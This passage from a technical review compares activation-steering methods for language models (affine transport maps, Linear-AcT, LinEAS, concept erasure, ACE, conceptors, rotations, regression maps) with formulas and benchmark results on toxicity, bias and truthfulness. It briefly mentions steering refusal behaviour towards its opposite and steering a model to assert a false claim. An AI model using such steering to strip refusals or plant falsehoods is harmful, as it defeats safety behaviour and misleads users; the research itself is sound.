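which is 1 in the example. Its square root is the Bures–Wasserstein distance between two covariance matrices, the subject of Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*.

Hidden states may not be Gaussian, in which case the map matches the mean and covariance but perhaps not the finer shape of the distribution. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) presents Gelbrich's bound: moving one distribution completely onto another changes the points at least as much as it would for Gaussians with the same means and covariances. A nonlinear method that matched the shapes exactly would therefore change the states at least as much as MiMiC does. *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable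 spaces* (2020) states that the formula still gives the best linear transport map for non-Gaussian distributions.

Abdullaev and colleagues conclude that methods based on the difference in means implicitly assume equal covariances. This is true if the aim is to match the two clouds of activations. If the aim is only to match their means, the constant vector is the best choice whatever the covariances are. Experiments are needed to show whether matching the covariances as well improves the text.

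### The gender gap in an occupation classifier

The first test in *Representation Surgery* used a classifier rather than generated text. The researchers turned short biographies from the web into one hidden state each and trained the classifier to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. Such classifiers often recognise male surgeons, for example, more reliably than female ones. To measure this gender gap, the researchers calculated the difference between the shares of men and women labelled correctly in each occupation, then took the root mean square of these differences across all occupations.

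Before training the classifier, the researchers moved the states of male biographies towards those of female ones. They used a small neural network with 96.8% accuracy to classify the states as male or female.

| Model | Gap, unsteered | Gap, constant vector | Gap, affine map | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, constant vector | Accuracy, affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 79.9% | 79.7% | 78.5% |
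| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 67.6% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 | 78.6% | 79.7% | 78.3% |

The affine map reduced the gap by between 40% and 58%. The constant vector reduced it by 44% in GPT-2 but only 9% in BERT and 3% in Llama. The affine map also mixed the two groups more thoroughly. With the affine map, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label, the share expected by chance in this dataset.

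A second classification test did not show the same advantage. The researchers trained a classifier to tell positive from negative tweets, and varied how strongly positive sentiment correlated with African-American English in the training data. They then steered tweets in Standard American English towards African-American English. The constant vector left the smaller gap at seven of the ten levels of correlation, and its accuracy was never lower than the affine map's. Matching covariances can therefore help a lot with one property without helping with another.

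### Toxicity in GPT-2 large

For the text test, the researchers computed both maps from the last-token states of sentences that people had labelled toxic or harmless. GPT-2 large then wrote 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, scored the continuations, and a larger GPT-2 model measured their perplexity.

The maps acted at every step of generation, but only on states nearer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one. An ablation removed this gate:

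| Intervention | Toxic probability | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Constant vector, gated | 0.16 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| Affine map, gated | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Constant vector, all states | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
| Affine map, all states | 0.03 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

(*Representation Surgery* describes toxic probability as a share of completions. However, the highest toxicity score among the 25 completions averaged only 0.39 without steering, so it is more likely the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion.)

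With the gate, the affine map reduced toxicity nearly twice as much as the constant vector, but it also raised perplexity nearly twice as much. Both lowered toxic probability by about 0.027 for each point of perplexity they added. The researchers tried the constant vector only at strength 1, so we don't know what perplexity it would have reached at a toxic probability of 0.09. Steering all states is one way to make the intervention stronger. When the constant vector was applied this way, both toxic probability and the perplexity of continuations were worse than with the gated affine map, although it was also steering many states that didn't need it.

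Without its gate, the affine map more than doubled perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text (last column), while the constant vector raised it by about one point. One likely reason is that the matrix also reshapes the distribution of harmless states, which already had the right shape. In the worked example, it would shrink the variance of the harmless cloud's first coordinate from 1 to ¼.

The gate also undermines the proof, which assumes that every toxic state gets steered. In the example, the boundary between the two means lies at 1.5 on the first coordinate. The gate treats a toxic state at (1.6, 0) as harmless and leaves it unchanged, while a toxic state at (1.4, 0) moves past it to (3.7, 0).

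*Representation Surgery* calls this long-form generation, but twenty tokens is about one sentence. The maps also acted on the last hidden state, just before the model scores the next token, so no later layer or attention step used the steered states. The test therefore can't show whether damage builds up through attention. Even so, one printed steered output already ends in "climate science science science".

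The researchers suspect that the maps worked less well than they could have because they were fitted on last tokens but applied at every step. At the end of a sentence, the model is predicting the start of the next one, and its hidden states may vary quite differently from those in the middle. This mismatch probably hurts the affine map more than a constant vector, because the affine map needs the covariances to carry over as well as the difference between the means.

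Methods that require additional training still did better. DExperts, which combines the model's predictions with those of models trained on toxic and non-toxic text, reached a toxic probability of 0.02 at a perplexity of 27.15.

### Estimating a covariance from few examples

Hidden states in GPT-2-XL have 1,600 numbers, so each covariance matrix has about 1.28 million distinct entries, and computing the affine map requires two such matrices. A sample of $n$ states varies in at most $n - 1$ directions. With 1,600 examples or fewer, the estimated $\Sigma_c$ therefore has no inverse, and $W$ cannot be computed from the formula.

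Having somewhat more examples than dimensions is still not enough. Suppose that both true covariances are the identity, so the right map only adds a constant vector, and that we know $\Sigma_{c'}$ exactly but must estimate $\Sigma_c$ from a Gaussian sample with two examples per dimension. In high dimensions, chance alone makes the estimated variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The resulting matrix scales one direction by a factor of 3.4 and another by 0.59. With ten examples per dimension, the factors are still about 1.46 and 0.76.

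The estimated mean is far more reliable than the estimated covariance. With 3,200 examples, or two per dimension, each component of the mean is typically off by only about 2% of a standard deviation. So even when the true covariances differ somewhat, a constant vector may beat an affine map because we can estimate the vector more accurately.

*Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) is more hopeful. It reports that the error in estimating this map depends on the dimension mainly through the effective rank,

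$$r(\Sigma) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance in any direction. If a few directions hold most of the variance, the effective rank is small and fewer examples are enough. But the result also assumes well-conditioned covariances, meaning that no direction varies vastly more than another. If the largest variance is at most ten times the smallest, the effective rank in 1,600 dimensions is at least 160. Hidden states with a few dominant directions would have a low effective rank but violate this assumption.

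One practical remedy is to reduce the dimension of the states first, as *Representation Surgery* did for Llama 2, using 768 dimensions. That suits a classifier that reads only those 768 numbers, but a model needs the rest of the state to continue writing. Another remedy is shrinkage, which corrects the estimated variances. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) warns that a nearly singular covariance matrix greatly inflates coordinates that carry little information. It uses an estimator by Ledoit and Wolf that keeps the estimated directions and adjusts the variance along each one. The most drastic remedy is to ignore all correlations between coordinates.

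### Linear-AcT: one coordinate at a time

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, took that last route. Their method, Linear-AcT, gives each coordinate its own scale $\omega$ and shift $\beta$. For GPT-2-XL that would be 3,200 numbers per layer instead of about 2.6 million for a full affine map. To fit one coordinate:

1. Average its value over the tokens of each sentence, which gives one number per toxic sentence and one per harmless sentence.
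2. Sort both lists and pair the numbers by rank, lowest with lowest. In one dimension, this is the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another.
3. Fit a straight line through the pairs by least squares.

If $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde b_i$ are the sorted toxic and harmless values minus their means $m_a$ and $m_b$, the line has

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_i \tilde b_i}{\sum_i \tilde a_i^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega m_a$$

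The printed formula has $\tilde b_i^2$ in the denominator, which must be a slip, because that formula doesn't minimise the squared error. If both lists have the same shape, $\omega$ is the ratio of their standard deviations. In the worked example, this gives ½ and 1, the same as the full map.

The two maps differ when the classes differ in how their coordinates vary together. Suppose both coordinates have variance 1 in both classes, but their correlation is 0.8 in toxic text and −0.8 in harmless text. Linear-AcT leaves the scale of each coordinate unchanged and only adds a constant vector. The full map shrinks the cloud of activations to a third of its width along one diagonal and triples its width along the other.

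Linear-AcT steers many layers. It fits the first, runs the model again with that map in place, then fits the next, so each map takes account of the earlier ones. A strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 blends the original state with the transported one:

$$h' = (1 - \lambda)h + \lambda(\omega \odot h + \beta)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. When the aim is to remove a property, the method also leaves any value alone that lies outside the range seen in the toxic examples. Those examples are sentence averages, which vary less than single tokens do, so this rule could leave many token values unsteered.

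The same researchers also tested the case $\omega = 1$, which they call Mean-AcT. It adds a difference in means at the same kinds of layers, fitted in the same sequence, so comparing the two isolates the value of the scaling. (With the range rule in place, Mean-AcT is constant only within the observed range.)

| Test | Unsteered | Constant (Mean-AcT) | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, toxic continuations | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
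| Gemma 2B, Wikipedia perplexity | 13.98 | 14.21 | 14.79 |
| Gemma 2B, TruthfulQA accuracy | 21.05% | 25.07% | 26.00% |
| Llama 8B, toxic continuations | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Llama 8B, Wikipedia perplexity | 9.06 | 9.56 | 9.56 |
| Llama 8B, TruthfulQA accuracy | 25.46% | 32.88% | 33.22% |

On toxicity, the two methods tied, and in Gemma the constant vector did less damage. On TruthfulQA, the scaling added less than one percentage point. Rodríguez and colleagues show that the standard deviations of toxic and harmless states differ in Gemma, so the equal-covariance assumption is false there, although this seems to have little effect on the results.

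*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) ran both methods on several models in its own toxicity tests. The scores were mostly close, and neither method was always ahead. (One comparison is unreliable: three of the four Linear-AcT figures for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model repeat those for Gemma exactly.)

Linear-AcT may be easier to tune than a constant vector. When the researchers steered Gemma towards seven everyday concepts, the concept appeared most often at $\lambda \approx 1$, as the theory predicts, and a judge model found it in 87% of sentences. The constant vector worked best at about 2.5, so a user would have to search for the right strength.

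These ties also cast doubt on an earlier result for clusters. Abdullaev and colleagues found less toxicity with CHaRS, their blend of cluster vectors, than with Linear-AcT, but did not include a constant vector in that test. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) compared CHaRS with a constant vector, Mean-AcT, in Gemma and in Granite, a small model from IBM. The two methods were statistically equivalent in all eight tests, with margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity.

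Makarov also proves that no matter how CHaRS pairs the clusters, the average of their vectors, weighted by cluster size, equals the difference in means. CHaRS can therefore differ from a constant vector only when the weights it uses to blend the vectors for a token differ from the relative cluster sizes, and at the default settings they hardly differ.

At strength 3, a sharper version with 32 clusters left 37–39% less toxicity than the difference in means in Gemma and 51–61% less in Granite. However, a nearly constant map built from the same clusters also left 14–30% less. At least part of the gain may therefore come from finding a better constant vector, so a comparison with the difference in means alone doesn't show how a map compares with constant vectors in general.

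### LinEAS: fitting all layers together

Fitting maps one layer at a time can't account for each map's effect on later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) keeps one scale and one shift per coordinate but trains all of them together by gradient descent. Its method, LinEAS, runs toxic sentences through the steered model and harmless ones through the original. At each steered layer, it sorts each coordinate's values within both groups and penalises the squared differences between values of the same rank. Training used only 32 sentences of each kind and took 564 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for Linear-AcT.

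One test used 2,546 prompts written to provoke toxic text. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations. The constant vector comes from a version of Inference-Time Intervention that takes its direction from a probe.

| Model | Unsteered | Constant vector | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 23.1 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 13.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 18.6 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 12.1 |
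| Qwen 7B | 25.2 | 20.7 | 16.0 | 15.4 |

LinEAS beat the constant vector in all four models, and its MMLU scores stayed within about one point of the unsteered models'. But the constant vector was applied at the same strength in every model and lowered Wikipedia perplexity in all four, so it could probably have been applied more strongly. The experiment also didn't include a version of LinEAS with $\omega = 1$, which would train only the shifts, so we can't tell whether the gain comes from the scaling or from training the layers together.

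Contrastive Activation Addition did much worse in the same experiment. At a single middle layer, it barely reduced toxicity in any model. At every layer, it cut Gemma's MMLU score from 53.0 to 26.9, close to chance, and raised DeepSeek's perplexity above 1,000. The combined steering was probably too strong. The residual stream carries each added vector forward, so adding the full difference in means at every layer counts much of the same difference many times. Mean-AcT also adds constant vectors at many layers but fits them in sequence, and it raised Gemma's perplexity by only 0.23 in the earlier work. The collapse was therefore due more to how the vectors were combined than to their being constant.

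Training the layers together made the biggest difference when the researchers combined two concepts by applying one map after the other. For a single concept, such as "night" or "elephant", Linear-AcT succeeded more often than LinEAS (82% against 73%). After combining two maps, both concepts appeared in the same text 1.3% of the time with Linear-AcT and 19% with LinEAS. Simply asking for both in the prompt achieved 17%. For one coordinate, the combined map is

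$$\omega_2(\omega_1 h + \beta_1) + \beta_2 = \omega_2\omega_1 h + \omega_2\beta_1 + \beta_2$$

so the second map rescales the first map's shift, and the order matters. Two constant vectors would simply add up, in either order, but the researchers didn't include them in this test.

With a penalty on changes, LinEAS can also learn to leave most coordinates alone. In the larger Qwen model, it kept its effect on toxicity while steering only about 1% of coordinates, and both perplexity and MMLU improved. Learning which tokens to leave alone proved harder. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained a gate jointly with LinEAS maps using the original loss, the gate's strength was close to 1 for every state. That loss compares steered toxic text with harmless text but does not measure how steering changes text that is already harmless, so they added a penalty for those changes.

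## Projections and rotations of the hidden state

Several methods pick one or two directions in advance and change only the hidden state's components along them, which avoids estimating a full affine map. Some delete these components, some set them to chosen values, and others rotate them within the plane spanned by two directions.

### Erasing a concept

Take two classes, such as negative and positive text, with means $\mu_-$ and $\mu_+$, and let $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. Adding $\delta$ to the negative states makes the two means equal, but we can only do this if we know which states are negative. Suppose instead that the same affine map must act on every state. The offset is then no help, because it moves both means by the same amount. The means become equal only if

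$$W\delta = 0$$

*LEACE* (2023), named for "least-squares concept erasure", proves that equal class means are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear probe trained with cross-entropy, or any other convex loss, from reaching a lower loss than one that ignores the hidden state. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank two classes with equal means better than chance. For example, suppose one class always scores 0, while the other scores −1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both average 0, but a random member of the first class scores higher than a random member of the second 75% of the time.

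Many matrices satisfy $W\delta = 0$. The most familiar one is the orthogonal projection, which deletes the component along $\delta$. With $\mu$ as the mean of all states, both classes together, it gives

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\delta}\,\delta$$

*LEACE* looks for the matrix that changes the states least on average. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance of all states, its solution for two classes simplifies to

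$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

The orthogonal projection and LEACE both move a state only along $\delta$, but by different amounts. Suppose $\mu = (0,0)$, $\delta = (1,0)$, and the two numbers in a state $(h_1, h_2)$ have variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1. The orthogonal projection sends the state to $(0, h_2)$, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE sends it to $(h_2, h_2)$, with an average squared change of 1. LEACE replaces $h_1$ with its best linear prediction from $h_2$, so it removes only the part of $h_1$ that can't be linearly predicted from $h_2$.

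Erasure gives the two classes the same average hidden state, so it can't make a text more positive than that average. *LEACE* uses erasure to reduce gender bias in BERT's representations. It also erases part-of-speech information from every layer in turn to measure how much language models rely on that information.

### Setting a concept to a chosen level

Affine concept editing (ACE), the method of Marshall and colleagues, turns the orthogonal projection into a steering method:

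$$h' = h - \operatorname{proj}_\delta(h) + \operatorname{proj}_\delta(\mu_-) + \alpha\delta$$

Here $\operatorname{proj}_\delta(x)$ is the component of $x$ along $\delta$. The formula removes the state's own component, restores the value typical of negative text, and adds the desired amount of $\delta$. To see the effect, define a state's positivity as

$$\ell(h) = \frac{\delta^{\top}(h - \mu_-)}{\delta^{\top}\delta}$$

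This is 0 for the average negative text and 1 for the average positive text. The ACE formula then becomes

$$h' = h + \bigl(\alpha - \ell(h)\bigr)\,\delta$$

The push is whatever the token needs to reach positivity $\alpha$. A constant vector instead adds $\alpha$ to whatever positivity the token already has.

For example, let $\mu_- = (1, 2)$ and $\mu_+ = (4, 6)$, so $\delta = (3, 4)$. With $\alpha = 1$, three tokens change as follows:

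| State | Positivity | After the constant vector | Positivity | After ACE | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −1) | 0 | (8, 3) | 1 | (8, 3) | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 0.4 | (6, 7) | 1.4 | (4.8, 5.4) | 1 |
| (0, 9) | 1 | (3, 13) | 2 | (0, 9) | 1 |

The last token is already positive enough, and ACE leaves it unchanged, but the constant vector raises its positivity to twice that of typical positive text.

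Many steering papers ablate a direction by subtracting $\operatorname{proj}_\delta(h)$ without adding back a reference value. In this example, that would give every token a positivity of −0.44, which is more negative than the average negative text. In a real model, the result could lie far outside the normal range. Marshall and colleagues found that plain ablation made RWKV, a recurrent language model, produce nonsense, while ACE kept its text coherent.

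They tested ACE on refusal in ten models. At a given setting, behaviour depended less on the type of prompt than it did with a constant vector. Some dependence remained, and the best settings lay slightly below 0 and slightly above 1. Replacing the orthogonal projection with LEACE didn't help and often made the results worse. They don't explain why, but LEACE requires estimating a covariance, which is much less reliable than estimating a mean.

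Setting every token to the same level may also be the wrong goal. In ordinary positive text, the word "the" presumably shows less positivity than "wonderful", but ACE sets both to the same level, taken from states at the end of the example prompts. Marshall and colleagues say that methods like the constant vector may be preferable when we only want to bias a model towards a behaviour.

### Conceptors

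A projection either keeps a direction or deletes it. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, use a softer version. They collect hidden states from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as "hot:cold, old:" for antonyms, and stack them as the rows of a matrix $X$. With $n$ prompts, they compute

$$R = \frac{X^{\top}X}{n}, \qquad C = R\,(R + a^{-2}I)^{-1}, \qquad h' = \beta\, C h$$

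The matrix $C$ is the conceptor, and $\beta$ scales the result. Without the scaling, $C$ is the matrix that best reproduces the example states subject to a penalty on large entries. The number $a$, called the aperture, controls that penalty. If the examples have an average squared value of $\lambda$ along one of the principal directions of $R$, the conceptor multiplies a state's component in that direction by

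$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + a^{-2}}$$

An aperture of 0.1 worked best in most of the experiments. At that aperture $a^{-2} = 100$, so the conceptor keeps 90% of a direction with $\lambda = 900$, half of one with $\lambda = 100$ and about 1% of one with $\lambda = 1$; a larger aperture would keep more of each.

This map is linear in $h$ and has no offset. A constant vector adds a component typical of the task and leaves the rest of the state unchanged, whereas the conceptor shrinks components that are not typical of the task. Since $R$ measures spread around zero rather than the mean, its strongest direction is probably close to the average state of the task prompts. The output may therefore closely resemble a typical state from those prompts, regardless of the new input.

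The tests used simple word tasks in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). The table gives accuracy in per cent for GPT-J, with the best layer and settings for each method:

| Task | Vector | Vector, mean-centred | Conceptor | Conceptor, mean-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5 | 31.2 | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Capitalising a word | 93.2 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 96.3 |
| Country to capital | 32.0 | 63.9 | 81.6 | 85.3 |
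| English to French | 18.9 | 34.3 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Present to past tense | 69.7 | 83.3 | 91.6 | 91.9 |

These are large gains, but the plain vector is a weak baseline. It is the average state of the task prompts, with nothing subtracted, so it also contains whatever all hidden states have in common. Mean-centring corrects for this, and on country capitals it alone closes almost two thirds of the gap to the conceptor. Even without centring, the conceptor still outperforms the centred vector on every task.

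Tests with one-word answers don't show how a conceptor affects longer text. A conceptor shrinks the parts of the hidden state that aren't typical of a task. This does little harm when the model only has to name a capital, but a long answer depends on much of what the conceptor removes. Postmus and Abreu leave the effect on general abilities to future work. They also note that a conceptor needs more examples than a steering vector does.

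Conceptors can be combined by rules modelled on logic:

- NOT: $\neg C = I - C$
- OR: add the two $R$ matrices and compute a new conceptor from the sum
- AND: $C_1 \wedge C_2 = (C_1^{-1} + C_2^{-1} - I)^{-1}$

Suppose two conceptors have the same principal directions. If both keep 90% of a direction, AND keeps 82% and OR keeps 95%. If one keeps 90% and the other 10%, AND keeps 10% and OR keeps 90%. AND therefore preserves a direction only if both tasks use it, whereas averaging two vectors combines everything in both.

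Joining two conceptors with AND worked better than averaging two vectors on three combined tasks, such as giving the French antonym of an English word. On French antonyms, it also beat a vector computed from examples of the combined task.

### Multiplying what is present

The simplest matrix is a multiple of the identity. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, multiply each chosen activation by one learned number:

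$$h' = (1 + \beta\alpha)\,h$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ differs between layers and token positions, and $\beta$ sets the overall strength. Scaling can strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model has already computed, but it can't add a new direction. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2-XL, with one intervention per layer and token, it requires learning 912 multipliers, compared with 1,459,200 numbers for a separate vector at each position in each layer.

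Multipliers and vectors were both trained to switch a model between two answers. In one task, the prompt falsely claims that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital. The multipliers switched the answer and preserved other tokens' probabilities about as well as the vectors did, while changing fewer places in the model. The vectors also lost more of their effect on new prompts, probably because they had many more parameters to overfit.

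For these tasks, the model already contained both answers, and only their relative weight had to change. Each position has its own vector in this comparison, so these aren't constant steering vectors. The multipliers are also tied to fixed positions, so Stoehr and colleagues had to make them a learned function of the activations to handle prompts of different lengths.

### Rotating in a fixed plane

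Most models rescale each hidden state before a layer processes it, so adding a constant vector amounts to rotating the state by an angle that depends on the original state. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) proposes choosing the angle directly.

1. Compute a difference in means at two points in every layer. Pick the one most similar to the others and scale it to length 1. Call it $b_1$.
2. Find the main direction along which these differences vary from layer to layer. Its part at right angles to $b_1$, also scaled to length 1, is $b_2$.
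3. Rotate the part of the state that lies in the plane of $b_1$ and $b_2$, and leave the rest alone.

Rotating every state by the same angle is linear in $h$, with a rotation matrix as $W$. It preserves the length of every state and the distance between any two, so no information is lost. But like adding a constant vector, it overshoots when a state already points in the desired direction, turning the state past it.

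In practice, Vu and Nguyen rotate to a fixed target angle $\theta$ instead. If $p$ is the part of $h$ in the plane, the steered state is

$$h' = h - p + \lVert p\rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

This map is neither linear nor affine, because it depends on the length $\lVert p\rVert$. For example, with a target angle of 0, two states whose parts in the plane are $(3, 4)$ and $(-3, -4)$ both end up with the part $(5, 0)$. An affine map would also give their midpoint the part $(5, 0)$, but the midpoint's part in the plane is $(0, 0)$, which this map leaves unchanged.

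The target rotation also differs from ACE. A state with $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the plane becomes $(1, 0)$, so it ends up with a fifth as much of the concept as the other two. All tokens end up at the same angle within the plane, but the amount of the concept still depends on the length of each state's original component in the plane.

Vu and Nguyen steered refusal and emotions in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For refusal, they moved the target angle around the circle in steps of 10 degrees, and most models changed gradually from one behaviour to its opposite and back. The models with 7 billion parameters or more stayed coherent at every angle. Two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles, including stock phrases in the wrong language. Vu and Nguyen suspect that in smaller models, other features share the plane.

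Their remedy is a gate that rotates only states with a positive component along $b_1$. This brought perplexity closer to that of the unsteered model. Gated steering mostly preserved scores on short general benchmarks, except in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where they fell at rotation angles between 160 and 280 degrees. Rotation can therefore damage text even when it preserves the hidden state's length, and steering fewer tokens was again part of the fix.

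### Rotating towards a concept

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, drop the fixed plane and turn each state directly towards the concept. Let $u$ be the difference in means scaled to length 1, and let $\theta$ now be the angle between $h$ and $u$. A fraction $t$ of the full turn gives

$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\left(\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,u\right)$$

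For example, if $h = (0, 10)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, rotating $h$ halfway toward $u$ gives about $(7.1, 7.1)$. Adding the constant vector $(10, 0)$ gives $(10, 10)$, which has the same direction but is 41% longer. If $h = (0, 20)$, rotating halfway still turns the state by 45 degrees, but adding the constant vector turns it by only about 27 degrees.

A gate sets $t$ from the cosine between $h$ and $u$. It is closed for states that already point towards the concept and opens as they point further away. The map would not be linear even without this gate. At $t = 1$, for example, it sends every state $h$ to $\lVert h\rVert u$, keeping only the length of $h$.

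The main test used TruthfulQA. The multiple-choice column below averages three scores. The last column combines truthfulness and informativeness in free answers.

| Model and method | Multiple choice | Truthful | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unsteered | 38.2 | 82.3 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| Llama 8B, Inference-Time Intervention | 42.0 | 89.7 | 45.0 | 40.3 |
| Llama 8B, Contrastive Activation Addition | 40.5 | 84.6 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
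| Llama 8B, Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 82.1 | 66.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen 7B, unsteered | 39.2 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 74.4 |
| Qwen 7B, Inference-Time Intervention | 43.1 | 99.6 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 7B, Contrastive Activation Addition | 43.2 | 99.0 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen 7B, Spherical Steering | 51.6 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 77.8 |

The rotation clearly scores best on multiple choice, but the comparison is less simple for free answers. In Llama, the rotation didn't increase truthfulness, and the combined score rose because answers became more informative. In Qwen, the additive methods made nearly every answer truthful but lowered informativeness by about twenty points, while the rotation raised truthfulness by four points with almost no loss of informativeness. You et al. write that additive methods consistently lower the combined score, but Contrastive Activation Addition raised it slightly in Llama.

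The table also compares a gated rotation with ungated additions, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from rotating rather than from the gate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* applied the same gated rotation along other directions and acknowledges that it didn't run an ungated version. Gates improved constant vectors too, so a fair test would use the same gate for both methods.

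### Does the length of the state matter?

The case for rotation is that a hidden state's length carries no information about the concept and that preserving this length protects the quality of the generated text. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested both claims in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

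To test the first claim, they trained probes on the full hidden state, on the state rescaled to length 1, and on the length alone. Rescaling never changed accuracy by more than one percentage point. Probes that saw only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. A linear probe on a single number can only apply a threshold, so it would miss a concept that made some states unusually long and others unusually short. Still, the results support the first claim well for these concepts.

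The second claim has weaker support. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two ways of giving every token's hidden state the same cosine $\gamma$ with the concept direction $u$. The first adds as much of $u$ as each state requires to reach $\gamma$ and lets the state grow longer, while the second rotates the state to exactly the same direction but keeps its length.

Suppose a state starts at right angles to $u$ and the target is $\gamma = 0.7$. The additive version leaves the component orthogonal to $u$ unchanged and makes the state 40% longer. The rotation preserves the state's length, so it shrinks that component to 71% of its original size. At high $\gamma$, the additive version usually had much lower perplexity and kept more general knowledge, with a similar average effect on the target property.

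They then rotated the states and multiplied their length by a fixed factor. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text relative to the unsteered model, and the change in the task score in percentage points:

| Target cosine | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 1.2 times the length | Task score, original length | Task score, 1.2 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
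| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

The extra length matters mainly at strengths too high to be useful. Aparin and Gaintseva emphasise that it cuts perplexity by a factor of 1.8 at the highest target, but perplexity there is still 84 times normal, and the task score is lower than at a target of 0.5. At a target of 0.3, which gives most of the benefit, the extra length makes almost no difference.

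They suggest that a longer state has more capacity to hold other information alongside the concept. This can't be the whole explanation, because the next layer rescales the state before using it, so its input is the same at either length. The length does affect the relative weight of later layers' outputs when the model adds them to the state. If strong steering makes those outputs worse, a longer state would dilute them.

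A comparison by Aparin and Gaintseva is less favourable to rotation. They tuned three methods to the same average cosine: adding a constant vector, adding the same vector and then restoring the hidden state's original length, and rotating by a fixed angle. Restoring the length made little difference to the results, but the fixed-angle rotation, which also preserves length, had much higher perplexity at large targets.

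They attribute this to how each method spreads its effect over the tokens. The first token of the prompt may be part of the reason. In Llama and Qwen models, its hidden state can have a much larger norm than those of other tokens, so adding a constant vector barely changes its direction, while a fixed-angle rotation turns it as much as any other hidden state. Later tokens often attend heavily to the first one, so disturbing it could damage the whole text. Leaving the first token out of the rotation would be an easy way to test this explanation.

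## Matrices fitted by regression on paired prompts

Suppose every source prompt has a partner that differs only in the property we want to change. We then know roughly where each source prompt's hidden state should end up. We can't get this from means and covariances because they describe each set of states only as a whole. Regression uses the pairs to find the $W$ and $b$ that bring the source states as close as possible to their partners' states.

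Herasymenko proposed this in an online forum under the name Iterative Sparse Matrix Steering, motivated by the argument that constant vectors push nouns and verbs the same way. It needs no gradient descent and takes seconds on a laptop:

1. Write pairs of prompts. To switch the model from English to French, each pair contains the same sentence in both languages. To make the model claim that the Moon is made of cheese, one sentence in each pair names cheese and the other names something else.
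2. Run both prompts through the model and record their hidden states at a layer.
3. Fit $W$ and $b$ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries in $W$.
4. Apply the map only at the neurons that seem to carry the concept, usually 20 to 300 per layer.
5. Run the source prompts again with this map in place, record the shifted states at the next layer, and fit the next map to those.

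Linear-AcT also fits its layers in sequence. Here a later layer can have no steered neurons, which Herasymenko takes to mean that the earlier maps were sufficient.

### The closed form

Let $x_i$ be the source states and $y_i$ their partners, with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. Centred ridge regression minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - Wx_i - b\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$. The offset carries no penalty, so for any $W$ the best choice is $b = \bar y - W\bar x$. Substituting this leaves a problem in the centred states. We define

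$$S_{xx} = \sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(x_i - \bar x)^{\top}, \qquad S_{yx} = \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)(x_i - \bar x)^{\top}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives $W(S_{xx} + \lambda I) = S_{yx}$, and therefore
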